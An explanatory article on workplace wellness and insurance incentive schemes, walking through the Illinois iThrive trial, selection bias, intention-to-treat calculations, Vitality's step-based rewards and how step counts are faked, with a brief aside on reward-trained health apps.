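# Paying to change behaviour: what randomised trials found, and what they imply for AI systems

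## How a programme pays for behaviour and how a trial tests it

Employers, insurers and governments run health incentive schemes, which pay people for doing things that ought to keep them well, such as attending a check-up, walking more or giving up cigarettes. The incentive may be cash, a voucher, a discount on insurance or points to exchange for goods. In the United States, where employers provide much of the health insurance, the payments are often part of a workplace wellness programme, a package of health screenings, questionnaires about habits, and classes or coaching.

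Suppose an employer emails Joan, a payroll clerk, offering her $100 to attend a screening, where a nurse will measure her blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, and $20 for every month in which her phone counts an average of 7,000 steps a day. The screening payment is realistic. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif offered university staff in Illinois $0, $100 or $200 for a screening and a questionnaire. Joan signs up, the nurse records her attendance, her phone counts her steps, and she receives the money. Her employer hopes that in two years she will be healthier, and perhaps cheaper to insure.

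Five links connect the email to that hope: the offer, Joan's decision to join, the activity the scheme records, what she actually does, and her health. The scheme pays for the third link, the recorded activity. Its logged metric, the number it records and rewards, consists of an attendance entry and a step count, which cost little to collect and are available within weeks. Her health is the target outcome, which the scheme is meant to improve, and it may take years to change.

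The payment doesn't guarantee the last two links. Joan may have walked 7,000 steps a day for years and only now remember to take her phone to lunch, which raises her count without any extra walking. She could also lend the phone to her son. The screening is harder to fake because a nurse has to see her, but having her blood pressure measured won't improve her health unless treatment or a change of habit follows. Even if she does walk more, her blood pressure may not change, because the extra walking is too little or she gives it up in the spring. A researcher therefore has to measure behaviour and health separately, and be just as careful about any surrogate, a quicker measure used in place of the target outcome.

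### Who gets the offer, and who takes it

Comparing the employees who joined with those who ignored the email can mislead, because people choose whether to join. A colleague who already runs every Saturday can earn the $20 a month with almost no extra effort, while someone with bad knees would have to work hard for it. If the joiners turn out healthier, some or all of the gap may have existed before anyone sent the email. That part of the gap is called selection, which means a difference between participants and non-participants that the programme didn't cause.

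A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the offer. Say the employer has 400 staff and a computer picks 200 of them at random to get Joan's email. The two groups will differ only by chance in age, fitness, motivation and everything nobody thought to measure, and chance differences matter less as the groups grow. Researchers can also randomise whole workplaces. J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes a trial at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club in which 20 stores offered a programme and 20 comparison stores did not. This design lets colleagues encourage each other without influencing the comparison group. However, the results are less precise, because people in the same store tend to resemble each other and 40 stores are a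 small sample however many people work in them.

A trial randomises who is offered the programme, but people choose whether to accept. The basic result is therefore the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone offered the programme, whether or not they took part, and everyone not offered it. Excluding people who declined would reintroduce the selection bias that randomisation removes.

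Suppose half of the 200 employees with an offer join, and nobody in the other group can join. A year later, everyone takes the same health test, scored out of 100. The averages might look like this.

| | Offered | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who join if offered (half of each group) | 67 | 63 | 4 |
| People who do not join even if offered (the other half) | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Everyone | 62 | 60 | 2 |

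The intention-to-treat effect is the 2 points in the bottom row. It is an average over people who went through the programme and people who never entered it. If an ignored email does nothing for anyone's health, the whole gain must come from the half who joined, and half the staff can lift the average by 2 points only if they gain 4 points each on average. The general rule is:

effect on participants = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (take-up among those offered − take-up among controls)

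which in this case is 2 ÷ (0.5 − 0) = 4.

The division is useful because no one can observe the 63 in the table directly. Employees without an offer carry no label showing which of them would have accepted one. Where some controls find their own way into the programme, the same formula works with the smaller difference in take-up, but the answer then describes only the people whom the offer moved to join. (It also requires that the offer drives nobody away who would otherwise have joined.)

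The 4-point figure assumes that the offer alone has no effect, which economists call the exclusion restriction. This assumption would fail if the email led people who don't join to start taking the stairs. If they gained 1 point each from it, they would account for half a point of the overall 2-point gain, and the joiners for the other one and a half. The joiners' true gain would then be 3 points each, but the formula would still give 4. The intention-to-treat effect doesn't need the assumption, so it is the safer number to look at first. An employer deciding whether to make the offer also needs this number, because the employer can't choose who will accept. The 4-point figure matters more to Joan, who has already decided to join. Neither figure predicts what would happen to the refusers if someone made them join.

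### What a comparison of volunteers measures

Without a trial, an analyst at Joan's firm would have only the left-hand column of the table. Participants average 67, non-participants average 57, and the programme appears to be worth 10 points. The 10 splits exactly into two parts:

participants' average − non-participants' average = effect on participants + selection difference

or 67 − 57 = (67 − 63) + (63 − 57), which is 4 + 6. The selection difference is the gap that would have separated the two kinds of employee if the programme had never existed. The identity is plain arithmetic (add 63 and take it away again), so it holds for every comparison of this kind, and a programme that did nothing whatever would still have shown a 6-point benefit here.

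Analysts usually try to shrink the gap of 6 by comparing similar people, such as women of 45 who joined with women of 45 who did not. This removes the differences due to age and sex, but not those due to being the sort of person who answers an email about a health screening, which employers do not generally record. Selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. A scheme that drew mainly people who had just had a fright from their doctor could look useless or harmful while helping them.

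### Reading "no significant effect"

Randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance, and a confidence interval shows how much this could affect the estimate. If individual scores at Joan's firm have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 200 has a standard error, its typical chance variation, of 15 × √(2/200), or 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.9 to 4.9. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

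By convention, an effect is "statistically significant" at the 5% level when this interval excludes zero. The one above includes zero, so the firm's trial would be reported as finding no significant effect. The programme in the example does raise the average by 2 points, but the trial was too small to show it. For participants, the interval is twice as wide, from roughly −1.9 to 9.9, because dividing by a take-up of one half doubles both the estimate and its uncertainty.

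By contrast, a trial with 20,000 people in each group might estimate a gain of 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.15 and an interval from −0.2 to 0.4. This result is not significant either, but it all but rules out a gain of even half a point, which is bad news for an employer hoping for 2 points. A summary would describe both trials in the same words, so readers also need to know the largest benefit the interval allows. Jones and colleagues used their intervals in this way to report that their trial excluded 84% of earlier estimates for medical spending and absence.

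Testing many outcomes creates the opposite risk. A programme with no effect on any of 40 independent outcomes will still produce, on average, two statistically significant results at the 5% level. Careful researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each outcome.

### Why the schemes spread

American law generally forbids a health plan to charge one member more than another because of their health. Wellness programmes are an exception, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 widened it. Before the Act, a reward that depended on meeting a health standard could be worth at most 20% of the cost of coverage. The Act raised the limit to 30% for plan years starting in 2014, and regulators then set a 50% limit for programmes against tobacco, according to the Federal Register's *Incentives for Nondiscriminatory Wellness Programs in Group Health Plans* (2013) and later guidance. The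 cost of coverage includes both the employer's and the worker's shares of the premium. In KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), an annual study by a health policy non-profit, the average premium for one person is $9,804, so the 30% limit comes to about $2,940 a year.

Under the U.S. Code, the limit does not cover a reward for taking a diagnostic test, whatever the result, as long as all similarly situated employees can take part. Joan's $100 is this kind of reward, but her step bonus is not, because the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury, in *FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (2026), count exercise targets as health standards. A programme with such a standard must have a "reasonable chance" of improving participants' health or preventing disease. This requirement is modest, because the statute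 does not require the employer to run a trial or measure anybody's health afterwards.

Employers could also cite *Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings* (Baicker, Cutler and Song, 2010), which pooled earlier studies and concluded that medical costs fell by about $3.27 and absence costs by about $2.73 for every dollar spent on a programme. The review appeared online two months before the Affordable Care Act became law.

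The $3.27 figure is less reliable than it looks. It draws on 22 studies, but only 15 reported what the programme cost, and the other seven were assigned the average of $144 per employee a year. It is also an average of each study's own ratio, so low-cost programmes with large reported savings raise it a lot. Dividing the average saving ($358) by the average cost instead gives about $2.50. Only about 30% of the programmes in the wider review used incentives to get people to join, so the figure mostly describes programmes that did not pay for participation.

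Selection is the larger problem. Nine of the 22 studies had a randomised or matched comparison group, and matching typically meant comparing participants with non-participants of the same age and sex at the same employer. The return in those nine was similar, at $3.36, but this is only partly reassuring because not all of them were randomised. Baicker and colleagues acknowledged that self-selection remained an important limitation and that studies with high returns were probably more likely to be published.

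Two of the three authors, Song and Baicker, later ran the trial at BJ's. After 18 months, according to J-PAL, employees at the stores with the programme were 8.3 percentage points more likely to say they exercised regularly, and more of them said they were managing their weight. The researchers detected no effect on clinical measures such as blood pressure, on medical spending or on absence. So the programme changed what people reported about their behaviour, but any effect on these other outcomes was too small for the trial to detect in that time.

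These programmes are still common. KFF's *2025 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025) covers firms that offer health insurance. It found that 83% of those with 200 or more workers had a programme for stopping smoking, losing weight or changing habits, as did 56% of those with 10 to 199 workers. Among the larger firms, 43% offered screenings like Joan's, and 62% of those attached a reward or a penalty, which makes roughly one large firm in four. Of the firms with screening, 21% tied money to the results, such as a cholesterol level or body weight.

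### The same chain in software

An app that tries to get Joan walking goes through the same five links: it offers her a prompt, she leaves notifications on or turns them off, the app logs her taps and steps, she walks or does not, and her health changes or does not. Its developer may train it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those followed by a higher numerical reward. That reward is usually based on recorded activity, as Joan's payments were, because the app already has that data.

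Joan responds to her $20, whereas the software responds to its reward by repeatedly adjusting which prompts it sends, to whom and at what hour. Training can therefore unintentionally widen any gap between the log and her actual walking, or between her walking and her health. Selection is a problem here too. Steps usually follow a message that reaches Joan as she is lacing her shoes, and nobody can tell from the log whether the message got her walking or she was already going out, unless the app sometimes sends nothing, at random.

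## Who joins a wellness programme: the Illinois trial

Joan's firm and the 6-point gap between its joiners and everyone else are invented, but a trial at the University of Illinois measured a real gap of this kind. Jones, Molitor and Reif designed a wellness programme for the university's staff and randomly chose who could use it. They also had payroll, insurance and gym records for the people who turned it down. They could therefore analyse the same employees twice, first as a randomised trial and then by comparing participants with non-participants, as most earlier researchers had done.

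### The offer

In July 2016 Jones and colleagues wrote to 12,459 employees who qualified for benefits and offered each a $30 gift card for filling in a 15-minute survey about their health and work. Within three weeks 4,834 people had completed it, which enrolled them in the study. The researchers then offered the programme, iThrive, to 3,300 of them, chosen at random, and kept the other 1,534 as controls. They balanced the two groups by sex, age, race, pay and type of job.

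iThrive ran for two years, and staff could take paid time off for all of it. Each year began with a screening, where a clinician measured weight, waist and blood pressure and tested a drop of blood for cholesterol and glucose. An online questionnaire about habits followed, and produced a score card with suggested improvements. Anyone who finished both could then take one activity in the autumn and another in the spring. Most were classes lasting 6 to 12 weeks, on subjects such as weight management, chronic disease, fitness and tai chi. There was also a telephone line for people giving up tobacco.

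The researchers also varied the rewards at random. In the first year, completing the screening and questionnaire earned $0, $100 or $200, and each activity earned $25 or $75, so a person who did everything received between $50 and $350.

Paying staff to attend a screening raised attendance, but the second $100 added less than the first. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois* gives the screening rates as 47% with no reward, 59% with $100 and 63% with $200. At these rates, offering $100 to 100 people costs $5,900 and brings in 12 who would not have come for nothing, or about $490 for each extra participant. Offering $200 raises the total to $12,600 and brings in only four more people, at nearly $1,700 each, because $5,900 of the additional $6,700 goes to staff who would have come for $100. Larger rewards had more effect on the wellness activities, where paying $75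 instead of $25 raised the share who completed one by about 12 percentage points.

Of those offered the programme, 56% completed the first year's screening and questionnaire, 27% completed an autumn activity and 22% completed a spring one. Participation fell in the second year, when the rewards were smaller and some staff had left. The first-year rates compare well with those at ordinary workplaces. Jones and colleagues cite a survey of employers in which fewer than half of eligible staff completed a screening, and at most firms under 20% of staff took part in activities. Low participation by industry standards is therefore not a good explanation for the results that follow.

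### Who took part

Staff selected themselves twice, first before the trial began, when 61% ignored the survey or didn't finish it. Those people had averaged $579 a month in medical spending over the previous year, compared with $506 among people later assigned to the control group and $465 among those later offered iThrive. They were also less likely to have run in a local race, and they earned about $12,000 a year more. This first round of selection doesn't bias the trial, because only people who had enrolled were randomised, but it limits who the results apply to.

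The second round took place among the 3,300 people with an offer. In the table, participants are those who completed the first year's screening and questionnaire. All the figures are from before iThrive started, so it can't have caused any of the differences.

| Before the programme | Average among those offered | Participants minus non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $479 | −$115 |
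| Had any medical spending | 88.5% | +5.0 points |
| Ran in a local race, 2014–2016 | 11.8% | +8.9 points |
| Campus gym visits per year | 6.8 | +2.2 |
| Smoked cigarettes | 6.5% | −4.1 points |
| Overweight, by own report | 53.3% | +5.7 points |
| In the lowest pay quarter | 24.2% | −6.9 points |
| Sick days per year | 6.3 | +0.5 |
| Worked 50 or more hours a week | 17.3% | −5.8 points |

The spending gap is $1,384 a year, or about a quarter of the average. It is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, but narrowly misses that threshold after Jones and colleagues correct for testing five spending measures together. The evidence on habits is firmer. About 16% of participants had run in one of the races, from 5 kilometres to a marathon, compared with 7% of non-participants. Participants were also roughly half as likely to smoke. Molitor told WBUR (2018), a Boston radio station,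 that a broad programme may do little for the staff who need it most if they don't turn up.

People who saw a doctor now and then were the most likely to join iThrive, while those who spent nothing on medical care and those who spent the most were the least likely. Participants were more often overweight than non-participants and no more likely to rate their own health as very good, so the split was not simply between the healthy and the sick. Non-participants had higher average medical spending because a few of them had enormous bills. Participants also included fewer people from the lowest quarter of earners and fewer of the very highest earners, so the two groups' average salaries hardly differed.

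Selection went in the opposite direction on measures of productivity. Participants had taken slightly more sick leave (which could be chance) and were clearly less likely to work 50 hours a week. People who completed the activities also scored lower on an index combining sick leave, pay rises, promotions, job satisfaction and job hunting. Jones and colleagues suggest that these employees gave up less by spending time on the programme. An employer who compared participants' output with everyone else's might have concluded that wellness classes make people less productive.

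### The same employees, analysed twice

Jones and colleagues then used two methods to estimate the effect of iThrive on the people who took part. The observational analysis leaves out the controls and compares participants with non-participants among the 3,300. The randomised analysis divides the intention-to-treat effect by take-up, as at Joan's firm.

The researchers made the observational analysis as strong as they could. They used a statistical procedure called the lasso to select, from a long list of facts recorded before the programme, those that best predicted either the outcome or participation. The list included earlier medical spending, age, sex, pay, smoking, drinking, chronic conditions and self-rated health, and every pairing of these. Few employers hold data this rich. The table shows first-year results, with standard errors in brackets.

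| First-year outcome | Observational, no controls | Observational, rich controls | Randomised, rich controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137.3 (68.6) | −$103.8 (61.9) | +$52.3 (59.4) |
| Ran in the 2017 race | +5.9 points (0.8) | +2.4 points (0.6) | −1.1 points (1.1) |
| Campus gym visits per year | +3.5 (0.8) | +2.2 (0.4) | +0.8 (0.7) |
| Left the university | −8.0 points (1.1) | −6.3 points (1.1) | −2.3 points (1.7) |

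The randomised comparison doesn't show that iThrive cut spending, got people running or kept them in their jobs. An analyst without a control group would have reported all three effects, including a saving of $103.8 a month for each participant, or about $1,250 a year. The randomised estimate is that spending rose by $52.3 a month, with a standard error of $59.4, so the 95% interval runs from a saving of about $64 to an extra cost of about $169. The trial therefore doesn't show that iThrive raised spending, only that a saving as large as $103.8 a month is very unlikely.

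The contrast between the observational and randomised estimates is weaker for spending than for the race. The observational spending figure falls only about $3 outside the randomised estimate's 99% interval, and it is uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving. Jones and colleagues also hadn't planned the observational analysis in advance. For the race, both estimates are more precise, and the randomised interval comfortably excludes the observational result. For gym visits, the standard errors in the table put the top of the randomised 95% interval at about 2.0, just below the observational estimate of 2.2, though the paper's text places 2.2 just inside the interval. The observational estimates all err in the programme's favour.

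As at Joan's firm, the adjustment couldn't remove differences that nobody had recorded. Suppose two clerks have the same age, pay and medical history, and both ticked "trying to be active" in the survey, as 81% of those offered the programme did. One has just signed up for a race in April, and the other has meant to start exercising for years. They look identical in the data, but the first is more likely to book a screening, and would be more likely to run in April even if iThrive didn't exist.

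Events after the survey matter as well. Someone who learns in August that she needs an operation has an ordinary spending record up to that point, a very large bill to come, and little reason to book a wellness screening. The bias left over from such a factor is roughly:

remaining bias = difference in how common the factor is × its effect on the outcome

Suppose that, after all the controls, 4% of participants and 6% of non-participants go on to have treatment costing $60,000 over the year, or $5,000 a month. That 2-point difference alone would make participants appear to save 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 a month per person. These numbers are invented, but the real data fit the pattern, because hospital bills account for $83 of the $104 that participants appeared to save. The job figures probably have a simpler cause. An employee who resigned in August was unlikely to attend a September screening,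 and so was recorded as a non-participant who left.

The controls removed about a quarter of the apparent saving and more than half of the apparent effect on running, but an analyst without a randomised estimate can't tell how much bias is left. Jones and colleagues report that their observational estimates resemble those in earlier observational studies, which suggests that Illinois staff weren't unusually prone to this kind of selection.

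### What the offer changed

In the first year, 40 of the 42 outcomes that Jones and colleagues examined showed no significant difference between people offered iThrive and people not offered it. The 40 included every measure of medical spending, sick leave, pay, promotion, exercise and self-reported health. The two exceptions came from surveys. People offered iThrive were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and 5.7 points more likely to say that management made health and safety a priority. The difference in views of management had faded by the following year. The screening effect lasted, which shows that iThrive reached some people who would otherwise have gone unscreened, although the programme itself provided the screening and offered most people money to complete it.

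Some other first-year results were statistically significant before the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, but not after. Among those offered the programme, the smoking rate was 2.3 percentage points lower and the share reporting lots of energy was 4 points higher.

The results changed little with a longer follow-up. Over 30 months, people offered iThrive spent $5.7 a month more than controls, with an interval from $33.8 less to $45.1 more. This estimate caps the largest bills so that a few patients can't dominate the average.

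The programme cost $271 per participant in the first year, or $152 for each person offered it, excluding paid time off and management. The first-year 99% interval for medical savings extends to $2.61 per dollar spent. This rules out the $3.27 reported by Baicker and colleagues, but the trial was not precise enough to rule out that the programme covered its own cost. For savings from reduced absence, the interval's upper limit is only $0.60 per dollar. The best estimates were that medical spending and sick leave both rose slightly.

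*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, a separate paper by Reif, Chan and colleagues, reported the clinical results. It compared the two groups on 16 measures that clinicians took 12 and 24 months after the start, including weight, waist, blood pressure, cholesterol and glucose. None differed significantly at either date. Average systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was about 122 in both groups at 24 months, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 1.5 points. Insurance claims showed no significant change in diagnoses of diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, or in visits to doctors and hospitals.

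Self-reported outcomes did change. After two years, 92.2% of those offered iThrive told the clinician they had a primary care doctor, compared with 86.1% of controls. This difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although the claims data show no significant rise in visits to such doctors. People offered the programme also became slightly more optimistic about their health. Before each follow-up measurement, Reif and colleagues asked staff to estimate their chances of having high cholesterol, high blood pressure, impaired glucose or a body mass index above 30. Taken together, these estimates were 0.07 standard deviations lower among those offered the programme, but none of the four changed significantly on its own.

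Reif and colleagues infer that employees expected the programme to improve their health. Alternatively, a first screening may have reassured some of them. Neither explanation implies that they had become better informed. At the second follow-up, those offered iThrive put their chance of having high blood pressure at 29% on average and controls put theirs at 32%, while nearly half of each group had a reading of at least 130 over 80. That threshold is stricter than many people have in mind, so the guesses weren't necessarily foolish, but the more optimistic group was no closer to the measurements. An employer who evaluated iThrive by asking staff how healthy they thought they were would have found an improvement that didn't appear in the clinicians' measurements.

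These clinical findings rest on incomplete data. At 12 months, 43% of those offered the programme and 39% of controls attended the follow-up screening, and at 24 months about 36% of each group did. If different kinds of people returned from the two groups, selection could bias the comparison despite the randomisation. Reif and colleagues found that the returners had similar characteristics at the start, which makes a large bias unlikely, but they could check only the characteristics they had recorded. The spending results cover the roughly two-thirds of staff on the university's main insurance plan, and the job records cover everyone.

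### Why earlier studies looked better

Of the 112 earlier estimates, 94 (84%) fell outside the Illinois trial's confidence intervals, including 43 of the 55 for medical spending and 51 of the 57 for absence. Some of these may have been too imprecise to contradict the trial, so the count shows how optimistic the literature was but doesn't prove those estimates wrong.

Selection is a likely reason the earlier observational estimates differ from the Illinois results, but it can't be the only reason, because the Illinois intervals also exclude 21 of the 22 earlier estimates from randomised trials. Some of those programmes may have been better, or have served people with more to gain. Jones and colleagues suggest that publication bias may also contribute, since studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

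They tested for publication bias with a method that the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy developed. Nothing about health changes abruptly at the 5% significance line, so if every study were published, results just short of the line should be about as common as results just past it. If they are less common, that suggests some non-significant results went unpublished. From the 40 earlier studies that gave enough detail, they estimated that a non-significant result was 0.37 times as likely to be published as a significant one. At that rate, if researchers ran 100 studies of each kind and all the significant ones were published, a reader would see 100 successes and 37 failures, and would think that programmes worked nearly three times out of four.

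After correction for this, the 40 studies still showed an average reduction in spending and absence, but chance could explain it. The calculation relies on only 40 studies of varied programmes, so the 0.37 is a rough estimate.

### How selection can pay the employer

A wellness programme could save an employer money without improving anyone's health if it changed who worked there. Participants cost less to insure than non-participants, so if free screenings and gift cards help the firm attract or keep people like them, its average medical bill falls.

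Jones and colleagues worked out how large this shift would have to be. At Illinois 39% of staff enrolled in the study and 56% of those offered iThrive took part, so participants would make up 0.39 × 0.56, or about 22%, of a workforce offered the programme in the same way. Each participant costs $271. In the first year participants spent $1,658 less on medical care than non-participants did. (This uses a monthly gap of $138.2 from the paper's text. The table above has $137.3, which gives the same answer after rounding.) If the share of participant-like staff rises by x, the firm saves 1,658 × x per employee and pays 271 × (0.22 + x). The two are equal when:

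x = 0.39 × 0.56 × 271 ÷ (1,658 − 271) = 0.043

So an increase of 4.3 percentage points, from about 22% of the workforce to 26%, would pay for the whole programme. If we use the gap of $1,384 from the year before iThrive, which the programme can't have influenced, the required increase is 5.3 points.

The trial found no effect on retention. After 30 months about 20% of the staff in the study had left, and the rate was almost identical with and without an offer. The confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than 2.4 points. The observational figures could lead a firm to think the programme helped keep staff, because participants were 6.3 points less likely to leave in the first year, even after the rich controls. The trial result is an average over all staff, so it could miss a programme that kept some healthy people while losing an equal number of unhealthy ones. The trial couldn't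 test effects on recruitment, since everyone in it already worked at the university.

Even if it worked, this kind of gain would go to one employer. The people with high medical costs would still have them, and would work somewhere else or not at all.

Selection also affects who pays within a firm. Research grants paid for iThrive, but many employers deliver rewards through insurance premiums. If 56 of 100 employees earn a $200 discount and the firm recovers the money by charging all 100 an extra $112, each participant gains $88 and each non-participant loses $112. At Illinois, 28% of non-participants were in the lowest pay quarter, compared with 21% of participants. Non-participants also included more smokers and had higher medical bills, so a scheme funded this way would, on average, move money away from the lower-paid and less healthy group.

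HERO (2018), an industry body for workplace health promotion, objected to this emphasis when the first-year results appeared. It noted that people with very low spending had also stayed away, and suggested that the programme had failed to reach the right audience. The published paper confirms the point about low spenders, but the average gap in cost remains. Failing to reach the right audience is also compatible with everything Jones and colleagues found about who joined.

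### The replies, and what came later

HERO's main complaint was that iThrive was too narrow and the follow-up too short. It argued that a good programme also changes workplace policies, leadership and culture, which researchers can't test by randomising individuals who share a building. The point about culture is fair, but the BJ's trial randomised whole stores and also detected no effect on spending or clinical measures. The complaint about time is weaker than it was in 2018, because the second-year clinical results and the 30-month spending results were no better. Two and a half years is still short for preventing heart disease, but many of the savings claimed for these programmes were expected sooner. The Illinois intervals exclude 39 of the 47 earlier estimates from studies lasting a year or less.

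HERO also defended comparing participants with non-participants and adjusting for their differences, because employers rarely agree to randomise. Ron Goetzel, a researcher who has evaluated many such programmes, went further and argued that methods such as regression suit wellness programmes better than trials do. Jones, Molitor and Reif replied in *The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* that they had run that regression on their own data and got the wrong result. This is a strong answer, because anyone who prefers adjustment has to explain why it should work elsewhere when it failed with unusually full records. Jones, Molitor and Reif readily accepted Goetzel's other point, that a more intensive programme with higher participation might have done more.

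Another critic asked why the clinical paper gave no measurements from the start of the trial. Reif, Jones and Molitor (2020), in *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs*, explained that the first screening was part of the programme, so the controls did not receive it. Without their starting measurements, the clinical comparison relies on random assignment having made the groups alike, and it is less precise than it could have been. Both groups received the later screenings, so the controls also got a small part of the treatment. That might hide an effect of screening itself after the first year, but it is unlikely to hide an effect of the questionnaires and classes, which the controls never had.

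The critics' strongest argument concerns how far the results generalise. The trial took place at one university, among people willing to fill in a survey for a gift card, and it tested a programme that staff could decline. Its results can't show how iThrive would have affected the smokers and heavy users of hospitals who didn't take part.

The researchers have since used the trial to study screening attendance, the one behaviour it clearly changed. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024), in *How Do Habits Form?*, followed 4,799 of the employees through three annual screenings. The researchers randomised the rewards again each year, so chance influenced who attended early, late or repeatedly. Completing a first screening raised attendance at later ones by 32 to 36 percentage points, roughly doubling it, while a second screening had no detectable further effect. An observational analysis pointed to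 the opposite conclusion about how the habit forms. People who attend twice are mostly people who like attending, and without the random rewards this preference is easily mistaken for an effect of the second visit.

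## What an insurer's reward scheme records

A clinician or class instructor was present for most of the behaviour iThrive paid for. An insurer that pays its customers to walk relies instead on a phone or watch to record their activity. Incentive-linked insurance is health or life insurance that gives rewards or lower prices for recorded healthy behaviour, so what it pays for depends on what the device detects. The South African insurance group Discovery founded one such scheme, Vitality, in 1997. Vitality now operates in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and several other countries.

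### From steps to a free coffee

Vitality converts each day's activity into points. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018), a study from the research institute RAND Europe, describes the main British rules at the time.

| Recorded in one day | Points |
|---|---|
| 7,000 steps | 3 |
| 10,000 steps, or a gym visit, or 30 to 59 minutes at 60% of maximum heart rate | 5 |
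| 12,500 steps, or 30 minutes at 70% of maximum heart rate | 8 |

A member who collected 12 points in a week earned a cinema ticket and a Starbucks drink. Walking 7,000 steps on each of four days was enough, and so was going to the gym three times. Members could score at most 8 points a day.

Points are only loosely related to how much a member walks. Someone who walks 6,900 steps every day covers 48,300 in a week and earns no points, while someone who walks 12,500 on both Saturday and Sunday earns 16 points for 25,000 steps, even if they hardly walk on weekdays. The thresholds give a member on 6,900 steps a good reason to walk round the block, but a member on 7,100 has very little reason to do so.

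Members with an iPhone could also get an Apple Watch for £29 upfront and pay the rest over 24 months, with each month's charge depending on the points they earned that month. The charge was £12.50 for fewer than 40 points, £10 from 40, £7.50 from 80, £5 from 120 and nothing from 160. A member who never exercised would pay a total of £329, the shop price, and one who reached 160 points every month would pay only the initial £29. That target was demanding, since someone who walked 10,000 steps every day would earn 150 points in a 30-day month and still owe £5.

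Behavioural economists call the watch a loss-framed incentive, because the member already has it and pays for being inactive. The coffee is gain-framed, because a member who misses the goal doesn't get one. Some small trials had suggested that people work harder to avoid a loss than to earn a reward of the same size, and Vitality designed the watch offer around that idea.

### What the insurer gains

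In *Enjoying rewards you didn't earn?*, a web page that asks members not to cheat, Discovery describes the result as a win for members, itself and society. That is fair if people exercise more, become healthier and claim less, but the insurer can also profit when nobody's health changes.

Suppose an insurer has 100 members. Fifty are active and claim £900 a year each, and fifty are inactive and claim £1,100, so the average is £1,000. If a reward scheme gets ten inactive members exercising and their claims fall to £900, the average drops to £980. The average also drops to £980 if ten inactive members leave and ten active people, attracted by a cheap watch, replace them. The insurer saves £20 a member in both cases, but the second saving comes from selection of the kind that could have saved the University of Illinois money.

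Rewards also help an insurer keep its members. A healthy person who never claims sees little in return for the premium and may look for another insurer, and a weekly coffee gives them a reason to stay. Vitality's *Time for more* (2026) promises the financial advisers who sell its policies that new rewards will attract clients and keep them engaged, and offers "even more value when they don't need to claim". It puts the rewards at over £500 a year for a member who takes a coffee and a lunch-chain reward every week and a cinema ticket every month. The scheme may still improve health, but its commercial success isn't evidence that it does.

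The insurer also learns a great deal about its customers. The South African news site TechCentral explained that under Discovery's older system, a member could hold gold status with 36 gym visits a year and a rush of health checks in December. Weekly rewards gave the company a running record of activity. TechCentral also reported that Discovery has told members that one extra workout a week cuts the risk of going into hospital by 7%. The insurer can use a link like that to predict claims even if exercise doesn't cause the lower risk, but the link matters to the member only if it does.

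### False steps and missing steps

The record is easy to fake. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2016), 14 people imitated walking while sitting in a chair, for instance by shaking a phone. The researchers used the data to train software that could tell the tricks from real walking, and suggested that insurers might want it. One of them conceded that the software couldn't detect when a tracker was attached to a dog. Fortune (2016), relaying a report in the Wall Street Journal, put a dog's daily total at 13,000 to 30,000 steps, so even a dog at the low end of that range would earn the full 8 points on the British scale.

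Sixth Tone, a news site, found traders in China selling devices for $3 to $9 that swing a phone to add 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour to its count. Many buyers only want to beat their friends in a ranking. But *Running for vanity*, an opinion piece in Shine, pointed out that companies including Ping An Insurance offered incentives to active users of WeRun, the step-ranking service in the messaging app WeChat.

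According to TechCentral, Discovery told members that "gaming and abuse" was occurring through unverified activity, and it tightened its points rules in response. *Discovery Vitality changes* (Ruzicka, 2016) reported that the company stopped accepting data from several fitness apps, including Strava and RunKeeper, partly because of cheating and partly because the apps integrated poorly with Discovery's own systems. It is much harder to establish how many insured people cheat than how easily they could.

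The record also misses some exercise that people did. A British member complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, about cashback that depended on her activity points. Vitality said some points were missing because she hadn't used the app often enough for it to share her data. In another case brought to the Ombudsman, a member's tracking company had recorded his activity on certain dates but hadn't passed the data on. So a member can raise their score by opening the app more often or chasing up lost data, without walking any further. This involves no dishonesty, and it is probably a bigger problem for researchers than dogs wearing trackers.

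### Did the watch make members more active?

Discovery commissioned Hafner and colleagues to evaluate the watch offer. Their data covered 422,643 members, of whom 91,000 took a watch. They counted active days, on which a member reached at least the lowest threshold. They compared people who took the watch with people who had only the weekly rewards, so the estimates are of the watch's effect beyond that of the coffee and cinema tickets.

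| | Members studied | Took the watch | Change in active days | Extra days a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 238,422 | 59,237 | +27.7% | 3.6 |
| United States | 17,648 | 8,302 | +30.6% | 4.7 |
| South Africa | 166,573 | 23,461 | +44.2% | 6.1 |

The study's headline result is an increase of 34%, or 4.8 active days a month. These figures match the unweighted averages of the three countries' results, in which 8,302 Americans count as much as 59,237 Britons. Weighting the countries by the number of people who took the watch gives about 32% and 4.3 days.

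Nobody randomised the watch, so Hafner and colleagues used a quasi-experimental design, which looks for something like a control group in ordinary records. They compared each member's activity before and after the watch, and used everyone else's activity to allow for the time of year. Suppose a member has 13 active days a month before the watch and 17 afterwards, while members without one go from 12 to 13 over the same period. The calculation is:

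(17 − 13) − (13 − 12) = 3 extra days

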